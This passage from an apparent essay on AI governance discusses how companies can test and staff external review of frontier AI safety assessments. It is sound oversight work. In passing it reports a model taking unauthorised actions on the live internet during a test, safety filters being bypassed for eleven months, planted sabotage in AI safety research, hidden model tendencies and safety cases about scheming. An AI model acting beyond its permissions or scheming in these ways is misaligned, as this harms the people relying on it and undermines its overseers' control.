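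The American results may be modest because a rotation changes so little. The new partner works at the same firm, inherits much of the same team and relies on the same client for information. Replacing one METR employee at Anthropic with another would be a similarly small change.

Replacing the whole reviewing organisation can make more difference. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a timetable fixed by law, so neither the banks nor the supervisors can choose who examines a bank when it is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that both gave to the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This is weak evidence for the benefit of a new reviewer, since the same agencies kept coming back. It mainly shows that some reviewers are consistently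 stricter than others, which a company that always used the same one would never discover.

There is less evidence about moving individual examiners between banks, as the New York Fed does, or moving inspectors between nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. This limit seems to rest on judgement, without any published comparison of what inspectors find before and after a change of inspector.

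The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows why the commission worries about familiarity. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had known about some of the signs, including acid deposits that kept fouling the plant's air coolers, but had not recognised what they meant. Inspectors can see a symptom so often that they come to regard it as normal. But the residents may also have lacked specialist knowledge of corrosion, in which case rotating them would not have helped.

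AI companies can't simply copy these time limits, because an audit partner reviews five annual reports in five years, whereas someone reviewing every new Mythos model would see five in about a year. An AI reviewer should change subjects much sooner than an audit partner if familiarity grows with each review, but a term of several years might be safe if it grows with time spent among the same colleagues. Nobody has measured which matters more, so a company could limit both the number of reviews and the years served.

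### Keeping what reviewers know

Overlapping terms are the simplest way to avoid losing everyone's knowledge at once. If a company has six reviewers on three-year terms and replaces two every year, four of the six always have at least a year's experience. Replacing all six together would leave a new team without any experience of the company. The disadvantage of overlapping terms is that existing members teach new ones what to ignore, so newcomers should list their own concerns before anyone briefs them.

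A company can bring more current technical knowledge into the review team by seconding an engineer to it for six months, then returning them to development. Secondees may end up reviewing their own work, or go easy on colleagues they will soon rejoin. The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity about anything they were responsible for in the previous year. A year is too short for a safeguard that remains in use for three years, so it would be better to bar secondees from reviewing any test, threshold or safeguard they helped to design until the company stops using it. They could still explain it to the reviewers. Secondees are well suited to technical questions, but they shouldn't have the final say on whether an assessment is adequate.

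Written records are the only method that works after everyone has left. Imagine that two reviewers know why the company accepted a particular risk, and that each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that both have gone after three years is

(1 − 0.8³)² ≈ 24%

A useful record includes the decision, the evidence, the assumptions, the reasons for rejecting each alternative, and what would make the company reconsider. Such records help newcomers notice changes. For instance, METR spotted an assumption missing from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report because the earlier pilot report had listed it.

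Records leave out much of what people know, such as which engineer tends to be overconfident or which dashboard nobody trusts. They are also sensitive, because a file that explains every weakness in a company's safeguards would help an attacker. Outside evaluators can keep the detailed file on the company's systems if their contract guarantees that their successors can read it and that the company can't edit it.

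A permanent core with rotating members combines several of these methods. NASA created its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, after the loss of Columbia, to do independent technical reviews for any of its programmes. A small permanent staff, including senior specialists, assembles a team for each problem from NASA's field centres, other agencies, industry and universities. The permanent members remember how earlier investigations went, while many of the experts on each team are new to the project.

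This is probably the best model for a frontier AI company, because the core can start on drafts early and the temporary members can read the final version without having seen the earlier drafts. The core may still grow close to the developers, or talk temporary members out of their objections. To limit this, temporary members should be able to attach their own opinion to the review without the core's consent. At the rate assumed earlier, a temporary member who reads the final version during the core's last week would add $10,000 to the cost without adding to the delay.

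## Testing whether the review works

Even a well-designed review team can miss most of the flaws it is meant to find, and the company can't detect this from how often the team objects. In at least four of its five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's overall judgement of the risk. This could mean that Anthropic judges its risks well, or that METR is too close to the company to press it hard, as Gyges suspects.

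The number of objections depends on how many assessments have serious flaws and how many of those flaws the reviewers catch, so very different companies can have the same number. The figures below are invented and assume 100 assessments at each company.

| | Careful authors, alert reviewers | Careless authors, tame reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments with a serious flaw | 10 | 40 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
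| Objections | 8 | 8 |
| Flawed assessments that get through | 2 | 32 |

Both boards hear about eight objections, but the second company lets through 16 times as many flawed assessments. A board needs some measure of what its reviewers miss to find out which of the two its own company resembles.

### Planting known errors

Someone outside both teams, such as an internal auditor, can plant known errors in an assessment and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 7 out of 10, their detection rate is 70%, but ten errors are too few to measure it precisely. A standard 95% range for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

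(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found, n is the number planted and z is 1.96. For 7 out of 10, it runs from about 40% to 89%. If the reviewers find 28 out of 40 over several tests, it narrows to between 55% and 82%.

Even ten errors are enough to expose very weak reviewers. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors on average would find seven or more of the ten about 1% of the time.

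The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. If the same reviewers find 14 real flaws, the total is probably about 14 / 0.7 = 20, so they have missed about six. With the detection rate between 40% and 89%, the total could be from 16 to 35.

Planting errors is a good test of a review only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Arithmetic slips are easy to plant but also easy to spot, so they would make reviewers look better than they are. Real mistakes from past work are a better choice. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, describes two experiments in which software researchers put 15 to 29 defects back into each of four requirements documents. These were mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later. An AI company could restore mistakes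 from its own earlier drafts, or copy known ones, such as counting a missing survey answer as a "no".

The auditor also has to choose whether to plant errors in an old assessment or a live draft. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a course that taught junior doctors to review research. The organisers planted ten errors in each of five published papers, and chose papers several years old so that the doctors were less likely to have read them. Planting errors in an old safety assessment is safe because nobody will rely on it, but experienced reviewers will guess that it is a test. *The present and future of peer review* warns that people who know they are in an experiment may not behave as they normally would. A live draft is more realistic, but the auditor must reveal every planted error before anyone acts on the assessment.

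Some of the test documents should contain no planted errors, since otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Reviewers should know that a few of the year's documents will be tests, but not which ones.

No AI company or evaluator is publicly known to have planted errors in a safety assessment to test its reviewers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Human reviewers fully identified only 17% of the flaws planted in AI safety research, and 16 of the 33 flaws were missed by every reviewer. A saboteur had designed the flaws to mislead, so reviewers may be better at catching honest mistakes.

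Anthropic's 2025 pilot report cited trials in which researchers planted faults in a model instead of a document. They trained the model on fake documents to give it a hidden tendency, and auditors found it. METR was not very impressed, because the tendency was so broad, common and easy to trigger that missing it would have been surprising. The trials were weak evidence of whether auditors would catch a subtle or rare fault. In its March 2026 review, METR also advised Anthropic to attack its own review processes, including its checks on code changes and training environments.

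### How many errors reviewers catch in other fields

Medical journals have some of the best data on whether review works. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

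If each reviewer catches 30% of errors and their misses are independent, two reviewers will together catch

1 − 0.7² = 51%

and it takes seven to catch more than 90%. With correlated misses, it would take more.

Software inspections seem to do better. Engineers often quote a detection rate of about 60%, though results vary widely between teams and documents. Neither figure predicts how well AI safety reviewers perform. A journal reviewer typically spends a few hours on a paper and can't question its authors, whereas METR can spend weeks on a report and ask for more evidence. But journal reviewers know what a sound clinical trial looks like, and there is no equally settled idea of what makes a sound argument that a model isn't scheming.

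A company needs to test its review even if the reviewers have good credentials. *Peer Review* cites a study of journal reviewers in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how good their reviews were. Tools may help reviewers find some faults. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers with training and a checklist-based tool were better than journals' usual process at noticing when a trial report left out required information. A checklist is less likely to help reviewers find an unstated assumption, which is often the more dangerous fault in a safety assessment.

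Even in medicine, few people directly measure whether reviewers catch errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* examined 22 randomised trials of ways to improve reviewing, and only two used manuscripts with planted errors.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A company can also estimate missed flaws without planting any. Suppose two reviewers read the same assessment without contact. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's flaws. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, the 10 flaws are about half of the total, which is therefore

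12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations, and software engineers have borrowed it for inspections. A common correction for small samples, the Chapman estimate, gives

(12 + 1)(10 + 1) / (6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 19.4

The 95% range around this estimate runs from zero to about nine remaining flaws, so the method can distinguish a nearly clean document from a bad one but little else.

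Shared training makes the estimate too low. Suppose the assessment has 30 flaws. Both reviewers are machine-learning researchers, and 20 of the flaws are of kinds they know to look for. They find 12 and 10 of these, with six in common, as before. The other 10 flaws concern how staff respond to alarms, which neither reviewer thinks to check. The estimate is still 20, but 14 flaws remain unfound instead of four.

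A milder version of the same problem arises whenever some flaws are more obvious than others. Both reviewers find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance (the same correlation that makes a second reviewer less useful), which lowers the estimate. If the reviewers instead divide the document between them, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is much too high.

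Better versions of the method allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that account for differences in how hard flaws are to find, how skilled reviewers are, or both. Having more reviewers also helps, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four. No formula can count flaws that none of the reviewers would recognise, so it helps to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

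*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what reviewers from a different background can add. Six outside reviewers used methods from older safety-critical industries to examine Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument assumed that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers challenged this assumption by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software got through ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone using stealth.

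All six reviewers had begun by reading the argument alone and listing their concerns. An organisation that does this already has most of what it needs for an estimate. It still needs someone to decide which concerns on different lists describe the same flaw, preferably without knowing whether a large or small overlap would please the company. No AI company or evaluator appears to have published such an estimate for a safety assessment. The two reviews of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report can't provide one because METR had seen the internal team's draft.

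### Comparing past verdicts with later events

Reviewers who approve an assessment are making a prediction that someone can later check. Counting catastrophes is a poor way to check it, because a period without catastrophes is likely even when the risk is far too high, as it was for the space shuttle before the Challenger accident.

A verdict is harder to check than the smaller claims that support it, such as "the monitor covers all internal use" or "the model can't complete this task". Suppose the reviewers give each of ten such claims a 10% chance of proving false within a year, and three do. If the reviewers' estimates were right, three or more claims would prove false only about 7% of the time. One year like that could be bad luck, but two in a row would suggest that the reviewers are too trusting. DeepMind's outside reviewers wanted a safety case to explain what observed behaviour would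 invalidate it, which would give a later checker something definite to look for.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some traffic had bypassed its filters against chemical and biological weapons for eleven months. The Next Web reported this under the title *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic then retroactively raised an earlier risk rating, though to no worse than "low". METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its sections on these weapons, as METR made clear at the time. The episode therefore suggests that outside review was missing from a part of the report that needed it, but it is little evidence of how careful METR is.

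A later event counts against a verdict only if the verdict covered it. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incident to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including motivated reasoning. The incident is a reason to re-examine the assessment of Mythos 5, but it doesn't count against METR's favourable verdict in March, which covered a different model, Opus 4.6.

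A review is easier to compare with later incidents when it states the dates it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. If an incident from those four weeks comes to light, anyone can compare it with what METR wrote. This may take time, because companies don't always notice incidents quickly. Anthropic reported that an incident in its testing in April 2026 went undetected for about three months.

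METR publishes a dated list of its assessments going back to March 2023. It could turn this into a proper record by adding the main claims it accepted, how confident it was in each and what happened afterwards. No AI company or evaluator is known to publish such a record.

### Counting changes, overrides and waiting times

A company can start keeping simpler records immediately: how often a review changed a conclusion, how often managers overrode an objection, and how long reviewers waited for a reply. METR publishes enough about its earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports to fill in part of such a record.

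| Review | Did METR accept the overall conclusion? | Effect of revisions on METR's list of issues | Time from objections to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot report | Yes | Fell from 23 to 12, including some new ones | Not published |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Yes | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed | 6 days |
| February 2026 report, automated research | Yes, because of outside evidence | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed in anticipation | More than 6 weeks |

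The last row needs explanation. METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March. When METR published its review on 8 May, 44 days later, it still expected the company to revise the public report.

On this evidence, METR's reviews have improved Anthropic's arguments but have not overturned its conclusions. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the conclusions may have been right. The record would be more informative if it also showed whether a review had led to a new safeguard, a further test or a narrower release, since these outcomes are more common than a complete reversal and often more useful.

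The number of times managers override reviewers means little without the number of serious objections reviewers made. Two overrides in a year would be unremarkable if reviewers had made 40 serious objections, but worrying if they had made only three. Having no overrides may mean that managers listen, or that reviewers have stopped objecting. No frontier AI company appears to publish these numbers.

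When a company reports how long managers take to answer objections, it should list unanswered objections separately, with their age. Suppose managers answer nine objections in three days each and ignore the tenth for two months. If the company averages only the answered objections, it will report a wait of three days.

### When reviewers aim at the measure

People who know how they will be judged tend to focus on doing well on that measure. If a company counts objections, reviewers can appear productive by objecting to wording. They may push for changes that don't matter if it counts changed conclusions instead. A reviewer who expects to be compared with later events can write that a risk is "low but not negligible", which almost nothing could prove wrong.

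Companies can also improve the figures by planting easy errors, sending quick replies that don't address the reviewer's points, or persuading a reviewer to call a serious issue minor so that rejecting it doesn't count as an override.

Grading objections by weight, as METR does, removes most of the reward for raising trivial ones. A reviewer who raises five objections, three of them significant, has probably been more useful than one who raises 30, only one of them significant. Someone other than the reviewer or the assessing team should assign the grades, because both have a stake in them. Asking reviewers for probabilities makes it harder for them to write vague verdicts.

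Keeping part of the test secret also helps. METR advised Anthropic to set aside some methods of testing alignment and never tune its models against them, so that good results on them would still be evidence of alignment. Similarly, an auditor testing reviewers can change the kinds of planted errors each time. Tying pay to any one of these figures would be a mistake, since each is easy to distort and most are based on small samples.

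Some reviewers will resent being tested, and looking for fake errors leaves them less time to look for real ones. But two week-long tests a year would cost only about $20,000 per reviewer at the rate assumed earlier, and a company that has never tested its reviewers has little basis for relying on their approval.

### A checklist for a board member or regulator

1. When did someone last plant errors in an assessment? Ask who chose them, how many the reviewers found, and how often they objected to something sound.
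2. Did at least two reviewers with different training read the assessment separately before discussing it? Ask to see both original lists.
3. Which safety claims from the past two years turned out to be wrong, and did any reviewer question them at the time? If the answer is "none", ask who looked.
4. How many serious objections did reviewers make last year? Ask how many led to a new conclusion, safeguard or test, and who signed each override.
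5. Which objections are still waiting for a reply, and for how long?
6. Which parts of the assessment did no independent reviewer examine?
7. Who outside management can order a review, and when did they last do so?
8. Will the reviewers give the same answers when no executive is in the room?
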